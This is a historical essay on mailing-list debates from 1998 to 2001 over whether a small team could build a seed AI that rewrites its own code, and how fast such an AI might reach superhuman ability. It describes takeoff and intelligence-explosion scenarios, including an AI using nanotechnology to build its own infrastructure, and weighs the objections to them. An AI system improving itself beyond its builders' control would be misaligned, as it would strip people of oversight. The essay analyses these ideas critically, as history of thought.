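# How claims that a small team could soon build self-improving general AI were judged, 1998–2001

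## The claims, the people who made them and where they were discussed

Between 1998 and 2001, a few people working outside universities argued that a small team could write a program with general intelligence in years rather than generations. General intelligence here means the ability to solve many kinds of problem in many settings, not just perform one specialised task such as playing chess. The most definite claims came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was eighteen when he announced his first design, and Ben Goertzel, who ran an AI company in New York. Both expected such a program eventually to rewrite itself and surpass human intelligence.

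Most AI researchers around 2000 built systems for single tasks, and they generally assumed that solving separate pieces of the problem would add up to a solution of the whole. Goertzel (2001) disagreed in *Webmind*. In his experience, the best way to build one part of a mind in isolation was often a poor way to build it inside a complete one. He also reported an estimate by Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who shared his interest in general AI. Voss reckoned that 80 percent of the people working in AI did not believe in general intelligence at all. Of those who did, 80 percent thought it impossible or very distant; 80 percent of the remainder worked on narrow projects for commercial or academic reasons; and 80 percent of those still left had the wrong conceptual framework. That leaves about one researcher in 600 working on general AI with what Voss considered the right framework. The repeated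 80 percent looks more like a guess than a count, and both men had an interest in portraying the field as nearly empty.

### Hand-built AI and seed AI

Goertzel took seriously the objection that there might be only two routes to a thinking machine. Engineers could copy the human brain closely, but neuroscientists did not know enough about it. They could also rerun something like evolution inside a computer, but the computers of the day were far too weak. His answer was that people would design a mind by working out what it needs and writing it. This is hand-built AI, in which people mainly write the mental structure or knowledge themselves instead of leaving it to evolution or to learning from data.

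Other projects of the time differed in how much their programmers wrote by hand. At Cyc, Douglas Lenat's team wrote common-sense facts into a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules in a formal language from which a program can draw inferences. Hugo de Garis instead used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies and selects candidate designs over many generations, to grow artificial neural networks on special hardware. Goertzel's program fell between the two, since it was supposed to learn a great deal from experience, but inside an architecture that his programmers had written.

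Yudkowsky wanted people to write only the first version of the AI, which he called a seed AI. In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message of 24 November, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It starts out less capable than a person. It redesigns itself to become more intelligent, uses that added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to build new infrastructure quickly with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. When a correspondent replied that he had come across the phrase months earlier as a name for artificial life, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, acknowledged that others might have coined it separately for something different.

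A compiler is a simple example of a program that can improve itself. Compilers turn the code a programmer writes into instructions a machine can run, and a good compiler also arranges those instructions so that they run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, a programmer can run it on its own code. If it makes any program run twice as fast, then after one pass, a job that took the compiler ten minutes takes five. A second pass gains nothing, because the compiler has already applied all its techniques to itself. To keep improving, it would have to discover new techniques, then use its improved self to discover better ones. The "seed" in seed AI refers to that last ability, which nobody had a general way to program.

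The arguments in the following years were mostly about whether each round of improvement would make the next one possible. If the gains shrink, the program reaches a bottleneck, a point at which more intelligence no longer improves the program enough to keep self-improvement going. If the gains don't shrink, there is a takeoff, the period in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

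Both the idea and the excitement about it predated Yudkowsky. He has credited the statistician I. J. Good with the phrase "intelligence explosion" for what would follow once a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself. Participants in these debates took the word Singularity from the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, and used it to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change expected to follow. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) had called the creation of such intelligence imminent and compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Yudkowsky added an account of how such an intelligence might be built and proposed building it.

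### Yudkowsky's design and plan

Yudkowsky announced "Coding a Transhuman AI" on 7 September 1998. In the announcement, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he described the document as "about halfway complete" at 210 kilobytes, and said he was releasing this temporary version for an online discussion of the Singularity. One of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", where "Power" meant a vastly superhuman mind. He did not say in the announcement when anyone might finish such a program.

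The document grew out of a disagreement with Max More, a founder of the transhumanist movement known as extropianism, who had written that he was sure human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead immediately to something drastically smarter. In *Human AI to superhuman*, a message from the same discussion, Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about cognitive science and so had an answer. He began listing the properties of a seed AI that would settle the question, and the list became a design. Its central component was the "domdule", or domain module, a part of the program that lets the AI represent one subject, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts bear on the AI's goals, and invent things within that subject. The most important domdule would deal with source code, since programmers have no part of the brain specialised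 for code as the visual cortex is for sight.

Yudkowsky's seed AI was a design on paper. In June 1999 a reader of the Extropians mailing list asked whether he had started building it. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, replied that he had been thinking about it a lot, and that he needed massive hardware, open-source volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and a computing community with the will to do it. Meanwhile he was designing a programming language. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, was less restrained when a rewritten version of the design document came out the following May, writing that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived."

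"The Plan to Singularity" introduced target dates for the work. Yudkowsky first told a small circle of supporters about the plan in September 1999 and opened it to the public on 1 January 2000, when Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, wrote that "the target date is 2010", provided that work began soon. This was a deadline, not a prediction of when superhuman AI would arrive. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, wrote that the project should aim at 2010, with 2005 preferable, and added that this was "not the most likely date". He believed that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity and that a superhuman AI was the best protection, so the AI had to come first. He accepted that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly, but thought the project could not count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020.

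The choice of 2010 fits what Yudkowsky then thought about nanotechnology. In an essay last revised in 1999, he guessed that it would arrive no later than 2010. Ben Garfinkel quotes the essay in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of Yudkowsky's forecasts written two decades later.

The plan did not originally claim that a small team could succeed alone. Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so he proposed creating an industry. Volunteers would develop an open-source AI framework called Aicore and a programming language called Flare. Businesses would adopt them because they made software cheaper to write and debug, and the resulting money and labour would advance the technology until a dedicated project could build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers. He cited EURISKO as evidence that a program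 of this general kind could work. Lenat had written it to discover its own heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a program's search without guaranteeing a solution. Yudkowsky acknowledged that little of his own system existed. He wrote that the first version of Aicore was "simply an idea", and Flare had half a megabyte of notes but no finished design.

### The Singularity Institute

The plan called for a nonprofit organisation, and on 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the US state of Georgia. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki, the institute's tax filing stated its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean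 benevolent towards people.

On 1 September 2000, within weeks of the institute's founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete. He explained in a note that the AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary, that the institute did not currently intend to use open-source development, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He now thought the problem might take fewer resources, because the new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" had improved his understanding of it. If that proved wrong, the old plan remained as a fallback. His position was now the one that critics would attack, that a small group could build a self-improving general AI by itself. His theory had changed since January, but he reported no working program that supported the change.

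The institute began accepting donations on 8 April 2001, when *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced that they would be tax-deductible. At that stage it was analysing rather than building. A notice to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, listed its subjects as seed AI, the goal systems of a Friendly AI and the Singularity. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* said the institute was also beginning to promote Friendly AI to other projects. In July 2001 the institute started developing Flare under a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin.

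Yudkowsky also made real forecasts, which date from 2001. That January, a member of the Extropians list observed that Yudkowsky's expected date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, did not dispute 2008 but said that his range still went up to 2020. His main reason for the shift was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. He argued that brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain needs enormous numbers of them working in parallel to do what a fast chip could do one step at a time. He also cited faster progress in nanotechnology and cognitive science. Another reason, which was hardly evidence, was that he had stopped asking how far off the Singularity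 was and begun asking by when he would need to act.

By October, Yudkowsky (2001) had given a probability curve for the date of the Singularity in *Re: Posthuman Politics*. It peaked in 2008–2010 and fell below 5 percent at 2005 and at 2020, assuming that the institute existed and that there was no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. In another message in that thread, he said that the years 2005 to 2020 covered nine-tenths of the probability. The two statements agree if he meant that the Singularity had about a one in twenty chance of coming before 2005 and the same chance of coming after 2020. Without an organised effort, he would extend the range to 2025 at most, and he thought a Singularity in 2050 was not worth planning for. He wrote "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong" and accepted that the forecast left him open to public embarrassment.

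### Webmind's schedule

Goertzel was further along in that he had employees and code. He and a group of friends had founded Intelligenesis, later renamed Webmind Inc., in 1997. By his account, 50 scientists and engineers worked on its general AI program, the Webmind AI Engine, at the company's peak. His working definition of intelligence was "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment", and he had the Internet in mind as that environment. Pei Wang, the company's director of research, instead defined an intelligent system as one that adapts while short of both knowledge and computing resources.

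In spring 2001, as the company was failing, Webmind Inc. said that its AI Engine was due to be finished in mid-2002 and would then "display true human-level intelligence". Goertzel made a more modest claim for the first version in an essay written that April. He wrote that if the remaining team found funding, it could finish that version in 9 to 24 months, or between January 2002 and April 2003. The program would hold conversations in simple English, learn what its users liked, predict financial data and adjust its own settings. It would be "significantly stupider than humans overall", though better in many fields. A version competitive with people might follow within a couple of years, and one dramatically smarter than people a few years after that.

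Goertzel expected to give Webmind the ability to rewrite its own source code over roughly the same couple of years. He reasoned that a general learning system could learn programming and AI theory like anything else, and perhaps more easily than it could learn about weather or sex, which it would never experience directly. Each improvement would then make it better at improving itself. He expected the progress from deliberate self-modification to superhuman intelligence to take years rather than hours. Webmind was therefore essentially meant to become a seed AI too, but only after its builders had finished a general intelligence and taught it programming and AI theory.

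### The mailing lists and the judges

Most of the early public criticism of seed AI appeared on the Extropians list, an e-mail discussion list of the Extropy Institute. More and Tom Bell had formed the institute in 1990, according to Vita-More's *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future* (2006). *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the group as techno-optimist, transhumanist and libertarian. It names among the prominent members the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of academic AI. Such readers were unusually willing to take superhuman AI seriously. Their objections were often to the speed or the method, as More's doubt shows, and their agreement that superhuman AI was possible is weak evidence of what a less committed audience would have thought.

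Supporters also had their own mailing lists. Yudkowsky started one for "Singularitarians" in March 1999 and screened its members. In the invitation, *LIST: Singularitarians*, he asked applicants not to feel insulted if he turned them down. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", followed in February 2000. Builders and supporters of general AI debated designs there in more detail, and with more shared assumptions, than on the Extropians list.

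Four groups judged the claims. Critics on the mailing lists, including More, Hanson and Eugene Leitl, argued from economics, biology and programming experience. Rival builders, including Voss, de Garis and Goertzel himself, knew the work firsthand but had competing designs to defend. Investors in Webmind and donors to the Singularity Institute judged by giving or withholding money, though they could do either for reasons unrelated to the science. Academic AI researchers had the most relevant training but mostly had different goals.

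In October 2000 Andrew Lias wrote on the Extropians list that believers in human-level AI had repeatedly embarrassed themselves with over-confident predictions of when it would arrive. As a result, he wrote, many outsiders saw the whole venture as a joke, whatever the merits of a particular line of research. Leitl (2000), in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, quoted this passage and called an earlier part of the message, which he left out, "very true stuff".

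## Objections from how intelligence and knowledge grow

In 1998 Hanson, then working on health policy at the University of California, Berkeley, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the Singularity. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks from 6 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) that conversations on the subject usually ranged too widely to examine any one idea critically.

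Hanson (1998) thought the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, would grant that superhuman AI might well appear sometime in the next billion years. Vinge expected it within a few decades, and thought it would transform the world within a few years after that. As Hanson read him, Vinge's reason was that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. Hanson objected that growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become far faster during the twentieth century without much effect on growth.

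Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that there might be a threshold, and that computers still did so little of the world's thinking that their effect might not yet be visible. If he was right, growth figures from before the threshold could not be evidence for or against rapid growth after it. The same problem came up repeatedly over the next three months.

### Max More's objection and Yudkowsky's model

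More expected human-level AI but not a sudden leap beyond it, "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that faster hardware would produce minds that think like people but faster, but he argued that speed alone would not make them much smarter. Vinge himself had observed that a very fast dog still cannot play chess. Cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to raise it, so More saw no reason for AIs of the same ability to do better. A fast AI would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would need the cooperation of slower people and companies. More thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

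The comparison with cognitive scientists has an obvious weakness, because they cannot edit their own brains. Yudkowsky built his answer around that difference. His essay *Singularity Analysis*, extracts of which he posted to the list, describes a self-improving AI in terms of three quantities (Yudkowsky, 1998). Power is the computing capacity available to the program. Intelligence is what the program can do with that power. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power.

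A more intelligent program can write better code for itself, which makes it more efficient, and greater efficiency makes it more intelligent. Computing power stays roughly fixed at first, rising only as fast as the computer industry improves its chips, until the AI is intelligent enough to design better hardware itself.

Whether the loop keeps going depends on how much each gain adds to the next. Yudkowsky wrote this as de/di, the extra efficiency (e) that comes from a little extra intelligence (i). Where de/di is close to zero, the AI has hit a bottleneck. At what he called the "Transcend Point", each gain in intelligence improves efficiency enough to produce another gain that is as large or larger, or at least large enough to sustain the process. At the later "Singularity Point", the AI's gains also increase its computing power.

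An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a program's first rewrite of itself makes it 1% more capable, and each later gain is a tenth smaller than the one before: 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. However often the program rewrites itself, its total gain never exceeds 1% ÷ (1 − 0.9), or about 10%. If each rewrite instead makes the program 1% more capable than the last version, its ability doubles after about 70 rewrites and is roughly a thousand times greater after 700. The two programs are equally capable after one rewrite, and their second gains differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. The speed of growth also depends on how long each rewrite takes. At one a month, the second program would need nearly six years to double its ability.

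Yudkowsky expected the worst bottleneck to be architecture, the overall design of the program. An AI that understood only the details of its code could speed up the parts it already had, but it would have to understand the design to give itself new abilities. He noted that EURISKO, which could not program new domains for itself, was a precedent for stalling at this point. He expected an AI that got past the bottleneck to improve in a "sharp snap upwards" from below the human level to well beyond it.

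Another reason he thought an AI would not stop at the human level was that an AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and accuracy at routine work. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov being able to have a million moves checked automatically in a fraction of a second. He thought such a mind would already be superhuman, and that its first big advantage would be in programming.

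Yudkowsky repeatedly considers in the essay whether More was right. He wrote that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, perhaps because any mind gets stuck at that level. He replied that a process directed by the genes, not human intelligence, wires the human brain, so the human level might only show where that process stalls. A program able to redesign itself could stall at a different level.

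Hardware made the outcome still harder to predict. A crude first AI might need a hundred times the power of a human brain, and so have plenty of capacity to spare once it learned to use that power well. Or human programmers might be more efficient than the process that wires the brain, so that an AI reached human ability on a tenth of a brain's power and then got stuck there through two or three doublings of computer speed. Yudkowsky thought such a delay could last ten years at most, but he did not derive the figure from the model. He also accepted that the right amount of hardware could produce a bottleneck almost anywhere. The model was useful for stating the question, but it allowed More's outcome as easily as Yudkowsky's, and the choice between them depended on quantities that nobody had measured.

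### Many small insights or a few large ones

On 8 September, Hanson challenged Yudkowsky to say where his estimates came from, if not from comparison with other cases in which intelligence had grown. People, he said, had been improving themselves for a very long time. If being smart means knowing a lot and being able to do a lot, as a six-year-old would define it, modern people are vastly smarter than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago.

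Hanson drew three lessons from this. Smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they make the easy ones first, so the remaining ones are harder. Growth is social, since a whole economy improves together rather than one creature by itself. Large, easy gains are rare, so most progress comes from accumulating many small ones. He added that people who tried to write AI programs had learned much the same. Hanson agreed that an AI should find it easier than a person to change parts of its own mind, but said that economies had also been slowly finding easier ways to change themselves. He asked why one isolated program should then find a long run of big, easy improvements.

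Yudkowsky replied the same day that his estimates came from having designed the AI. He argued that nature contained no intelligence that rewrote itself, so analogies were the wrong tool. An AI of this kind, he said, would go through "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each gain either is large enough to lead to the next or is not. He thought AI research had gone the same way, with a few big successes among many failures. His examples were HEARSAY II, a program for understanding speech; David Marr's theory of vision; neural networks; Copycat, a program that makes analogies; and EURISKO.

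Hanson pointed out that this was also an analogy, with the history of AI in place of the history of humanity. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) proposed a test. If a half-dozen big insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anybody else. This was plainly not the case, since good AI programmers needed years of reading and experience, which suggested that they depended on many small insights. Hanson added that Lenat had come to that view after EURISKO, and the two men disagreed about whether Lenat was right.

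Yudkowsky answered the challenge by summarising each of his five examples in a sentence or two. The idea behind neural networks, for instance, was to capture a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He compared these ideas with general relativity, whose central idea, that gravity is the curvature of space-time, can be written in two sentences but takes years to understand. He called it one big, complex insight, but one within a body of science made up of many small insights, some medium ones and a few large ones.

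That answer supported much of Hanson's argument. If a big insight is useful only to someone who already has many small ones, a seed AI would need the small ones too, and would have to get them from its programmers or work them out itself. Yudkowsky also cited a news report on the evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr, whose mathematical model implied that species adapt through a few major mutations and many more minor ones. Yudkowsky took this as support for big jumps, but it fits Hanson's account about as well. Deciding between the two views would have required measuring how much of the total improvement came from the few large steps, and neither man offered a figure for evolution or for AI.

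### Jumps in level and jumps in growth rate

Both men accepted that history contains sudden changes. Yudkowsky appealed to punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. His main example was the rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe. He conceded that human genetic evolution had been slow and gradual for the past 50,000 years, but thought this period was too short to show the pattern.

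Hanson replied that such breakthroughs had changed growth rates but had not suddenly changed the quantities that were growing. If an economy that used to double every thousand years begins to double every fifteen, it is only about 5% larger after a year. Hanson noted that the number of Cro-Magnons did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. He accepted that growth might well speed up again, but thought that faster growth fell far short of godlike AI within weeks.

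Yudkowsky thought the comparison mixed up different quantities. Evolution had made people smarter, and smarter people had then produced more culture and more people, but their intelligence had not sped up evolution or made people smarter still. He described human intelligence ("A") as being optimised by evolution ("B"), whereas a seed AI ("C") would be optimised by itself. Even if people took control of their own genes, he argued, their loop of self-improvement would be longer than that of a program rewriting itself.

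Hanson argued that culture had already improved itself. The human genome had hardly changed in 50,000 years, he said, and nearly all the progress since then had come from adults changing what they taught the young. Cultures were therefore fully "self-enhancing" by Yudkowsky's standard, yet they had not exploded. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was again looking at too short a period, and that anyone could find a stretch with no big wins by starting just after the last one. This reply addressed the timing of the jumps but did not explain why feedback through culture should be so different from feedback through code.

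Yudkowsky expressed the difference as an equation, y′ = P(y), where y is the AI's ability, y′ is how fast that ability is changing, and P stands for progress. The AI's rate of improvement depends on the ability it has already reached, while the rate for a species shaped by evolution depends on something outside the species. He called the equation an analogy that showed what was wrong with other analogies, and said he would bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would not follow it. He based his forecast on how he thought his own design would behave, and marked the last stages of the forecast as guesses.

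He was right not to rest the forecast on the equation, because feedback alone allows almost any pattern of growth, depending on the shape of P. If P(y) is proportional to y, ability grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If it is proportional to y², ability reaches infinity in a finite time. If it is proportional to 1/y, because each advance makes the next one harder, ability grows only as the square root of time. If P(y) falls to zero at some level, the AI stops improving there. Hanson's point that easy improvements come first and Yudkowsky's point about sudden snaps were both claims about the shape of P.

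On 11 September Yudkowsky wrote that they could argue about how a specific AI would behave, or they could go on "battling analogies", which would never resolve anything. Hanson, losing patience, answered that he found Yudkowsky's analysis opaque and its assumptions unusual, and that he had wanted to discuss Vinge's argument in any case. Yudkowsky replied that it would count against him if there were no big wins to be had in intelligence, and that this objection would probably apply to every version of the Singularity. The same day, Finney raised a more basic problem. Yudkowsky described machines that designed better machines, which designed better ones in turn, and Finney asked what they were better at. He argued that "better" had no meaning without some outside standard, though IQ tests might do at the beginning. Neither Yudkowsky's i nor his y had a unit, so the curve would have been hard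 to plot even with a working program to observe.

On 17 September Hanson asked Yudkowsky which other growth processes, if any, he would accept as relevant, and offered a list that included the evolution of the biosphere, economic growth, animal learning, the growth of cities and scientific progress. A day later Hanson discussed a passage in one of Yudkowsky's earlier essays, calling the passage the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen. The argument starts from the premise that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Once computers as able as people do the engineering, the first doubling takes two years. The engineers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so speed becomes infinite after four years.

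Hanson compared this with the historical record. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but computers had not begun doubling in power three times as often. He also doubted that anyone expected twice as many hardware engineers to halve the doubling time. This was the best use of evidence in the exchange, though it concerned adding engineers, while Yudkowsky's story was about making the same engineers faster. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage only to illustrate positive feedback. He gave a more personal reason for expecting a Singularity: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." With as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could have a superhuman AI running within five years. His confidence was only slight evidence that his design would work, because no part of it had ever run.

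Yudkowsky made his best abstract argument a week later. Hanson had objected that mentioning feedback was not enough to show that there would be a sudden and lasting acceleration. Yudkowsky answered with a series in which each new gain in intelligence depends on the total of all earlier gains. He could imagine such a series going flat or jumping, but could see no realistic way for it to rise at a steady rate. He argued that a program cannot apply the same trick to itself over and over, which is also why a compiler gains nothing from a second pass over its own code.

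In the invented example above, steady 1% gains require each gain to be exactly as large as the last. Improvement dies away if each gain is slightly smaller than the last and accelerates if each is slightly larger, so steady progress seems to be a coincidence. But economies also feed their gains back into further growth, and the richest ones had grown at fairly steady rates for a century or more. Their growth may have stayed steady because problems became harder about as fast as people became better at solving them. The two men could not settle whether the same would happen inside one program. They resumed the argument in 2008, in a debate that MIRI (2013) later published as a book.

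### Billy Brown's formula

In December 1998 Billy Brown, a computer engineer on the list, restarted the discussion by arguing that the more advanced a technology becomes, the more work it takes to improve. He pointed to the steep rise in the human effort needed to design each new generation of processors. He therefore expected a slow takeoff, in which a self-improving AI would make sudden jumps separated by long waits for faster hardware. He thought the AI would probably need nanotechnology to build a computer big enough for a superintelligence, but would already have to be close to superintelligent to design the nanotechnology. Leitl (1998), in *Challenge of Design Complexity*, quoted Brown's argument at length and objected that living things are the most complex machines known and nobody designed them, so the limits of designers need not limit how complex a machine can become.

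Hanson referred Brown to remarks Hanson had made about easy improvements running out, but Brown thought his own argument was different. Brown (1998) wrote in *Challenge of Design Complexity* that if an AI raises its own IQ by 1%, nobody learns how hard the next 1% will be. It might be 10% harder, half a percent harder, or no harder, and the only way to find out is to try. Hanson replied that he had been saying the same thing, since he had criticised people for assuming that the task stays equally hard.

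Brown did think one prediction was safe. An AI that keeps improving a single narrow ability will eventually reach diminishing returns, because its other abilities can no longer cope with the growing complexity of the design. He had seen the same happen in technology, where a field that pulls ahead of the rest has to wait for advances elsewhere. A society that works on enough different things at once can avoid the trap, and he thought modern society was doing so. He summed up his view of technological progress in a formula:

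progress per unit of time = (R × P × I) / (T × C)

- R is the resources available to each researcher.
- P is the number of researchers.
- I is the researchers' average intelligence.
- T is the current level of technological sophistication.
- C is the time and effort researchers need to communicate with one another.

Hanson thought Brown must have put T in the wrong place, but Brown had put it there deliberately. He explained that advanced technologies are harder to invent than primitive ones, so a higher T slows progress. He argued that R × P had still grown faster than T × C over the previous 500 years, because new technology made societies richer and communication cheaper. On its own, he thought, this trend would bring a century or two of steadily accelerating progress before ordinary people could no longer keep up. Once people or machines could also raise I, progress would explode within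 a few dozen rounds of feedback.

The formula shows more clearly than anything else in these exchanges which factors speed progress and which slow it, but it does not by itself lead to Brown's conclusion. If progress means growth in T, and technology raises R × P × I / C in proportion to some power of T, say Tˢ, then T grows at a rate proportional to Tˢ⁻¹. Growth slows in percentage terms if s is less than 2, is exponential if s is exactly 2, and is faster than exponential if s is greater than 2. Brown's forecast needed s to be above 2, at least once intelligence could be enhanced. He acknowledged that nobody knew the coefficients but thought this mattered little, since all the quantities grew geometrically. The uncertainty matters a great deal, however, because which of these outcomes occurs depends on the exponent.

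Hanson asked for a specific mathematical model, and Brown replied that a detailed one was impractical because most of the terms could not be reduced to simple numbers. Hanson also asked for evidence of the acceleration, since economic trends over the previous half-century showed none. When Brown said he meant technology, not the economy, Hanson answered that patent statistics, if anything, showed progress slowing down. Patents are a poor measure of invention, but Brown did not offer a better one.

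In the same thread, Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question of feedback. Hanson had earlier noted that average IQ scores rose steadily through the twentieth century without accelerating, and that computer speeds kept doubling at the same rate even as engineers' design software improved. Yudkowsky argued that neither case involved real feedback, because better schooling improves brains but not the evolutionary process that produced them, and better chips do not improve the brains of chip designers. To Hanson this sounded like a "magic something else", since Yudkowsky did not count improvements in knowledge, IQ, communication or design tools as gains in the kind of intelligence that mattered. Hanson wrote that there might or might not be some hidden quantity that had long stayed constant and would change everything once it moved.

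The phrase is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky had identified the "something" as the basic design of the mind, which no school or software had ever altered. But Hanson was right that history contained no evidence of what altering it would do. Mike Lorrey (1998) took a position between them. He agreed that real feedback would begin only when technology raised the upper limit of human intelligence, but expected diminishing returns after that because people would make the cheap and easy improvements first.

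### Vinge's odds

Vinge, who had started the discussion, was less committed to a sudden takeoff than Hanson had supposed. In mid-September he called it foolish to bet, but ranked the possible outcomes from most to least likely. He put a very hard (extremely sudden) takeoff from "fine-grained distribution", meaning networks of great numbers of small computing devices, first. The second outcome was no Singularity at all, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage the complexity of their programs. The amplification of human intelligence by computers tied for third with "Metaman", a gradual merging of people and machines into a kind of global organism.

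He attached no probabilities to the list, so it does not show how far apart in likelihood he placed the first two outcomes. But neither favored a small team writing a mind by hand, since the first would come out of networks and the second would probably defeat such a team along with everybody else. Hanson gave up pressing Vinge for specifics. He wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the change would come and was not willing to elaborate on or defend them.

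Vinge had described the failure in more detail in his replies to the commentators. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why superhuman AI had never arrived by citing "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each doubling of computer speed would then add the same amount of ability, so exponentially better computers would produce only steady, unspectacular progress. He did not claim that the law was true. He suggested watching how programmers built very large systems to see which outcome was more likely. He would bet on the failure if they kept to deterministic engineering, and expect the Singularity if they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology.

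## Objections from software engineering and evolution

Hanson and More argued from history, while Eugene Leitl argued from the experience of writing programs. Leitl posted to the Extropians list from a university address in Munich and was mainly interested in circuits built from molecules. On 1 September 1999 he wrote that "human-coded AI will never become relevant". He thought people could set up the conditions in which intelligence might emerge, but could not write it all by hand.

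He believed AI was possible but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to build it. He expected building AI to be easier than enhancing human intelligence, provided that hardware kept improving and the builders relied mostly on evolution. He also thought the resulting AI would be very dangerous.

### The limit on what people can design

Leitl explained his reasoning most clearly in February 2002, in a message that Samantha Atkins, another member of these lists, quoted and answered. He wrote that each programmer can build systems only up to a certain complexity, and that a team's limit is not much higher than an individual's and may be lower if the team is large. He called this basic software engineering knowledge. He predicted that engineers who tried to code general intelligence explicitly would fall short, because it is not a property of simple systems.

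Niklaus Wirth, the designer of the programming language Pascal, had reached a similar conclusion about teams. In a 1995 essay that Gruber (2024) quotes, he wrote that communication problems grow with the size of the team. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk to each other, while the 50 people at Webmind formed 1,225. But Wirth also rejected the idea that complex systems require armies of programmers. His argument favors a small AI team only if a mind can be built as the kind of system he wanted, one small enough for a single person to understand in detail.

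Atkins replied that designers can get around the ceiling by splitting a system into subsystems, each simple enough for someone to manage. The whole can then be more complex than anyone could manage at once, as long as the connections between the subsystems are also simple enough. For example, if a program has 10,000 parts and any part can affect any other, there are about 50 million pairs to consider. If the designers divide it into 100 subsystems of 100 parts, and the subsystems affect one another only as wholes, nobody has to consider more than 4,950 pairs at a time. Programmers have built very large systems this way. Lecture slides from KAIST, a university in South Korea, say the core of the Linux operating system had millions of lines of code in 2024, and list modularity among the standard ways of coping with complexity.

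So Leitl's ceiling was not absolute, but Atkins's method depends on finding the right divisions. She said the result depends heavily on who makes them and how well that person foresees the interactions. Nobody knew where to divide a mind. Damien Sullivan, another list member, pointed out in 2001 that the brain is at least specialised, with areas important for recognising faces and for parts of language, but he doubted that it had anything like the clean interfaces programmers put between modules. Goertzel had also found that parts built in isolation often fit badly into a complete mind, which suggests that the task would be hard to divide.

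Atkins's second answer to Leitl's prediction was "So we do a seed." If people need to write only a simple beginning, the ceiling may not matter. Leitl rejected this in June 2002, writing that a seed was as complex as an AI. He asked how many bits it takes to specify a human baby, and where an AI's builders would get the equivalent. He thought the rule for updating each element of an AI might be quite simple, but nearly all the detail would be in the pattern of information stored in those elements, which no team could write.

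This was the most important disagreement about the ceiling, and neither side had a measurement. A newborn baby is a poor guide to the minimum complexity needed for intelligence, because there may be simpler ways to produce it. Darin Sunley had made that point in an earlier thread, writing that there was no reason to believe the human brain was the simplest possible mind of its ability. But even if a simpler mind is possible, a small team might not be able to find one.

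### Evolution as the alternative

Leitl's alternative was an evolutionary algorithm, which works in four steps:

1. The programmer creates a population of candidate designs, each written as a string of symbols that the computer can alter.
2. The computer tries out each candidate and gives it a score, using a rule called the fitness function.
3. It discards the low scorers and copies the high scorers with small random changes, or mutations, sometimes combining parts of two candidates.
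4. It repeats the process with the new population, often for many generations.

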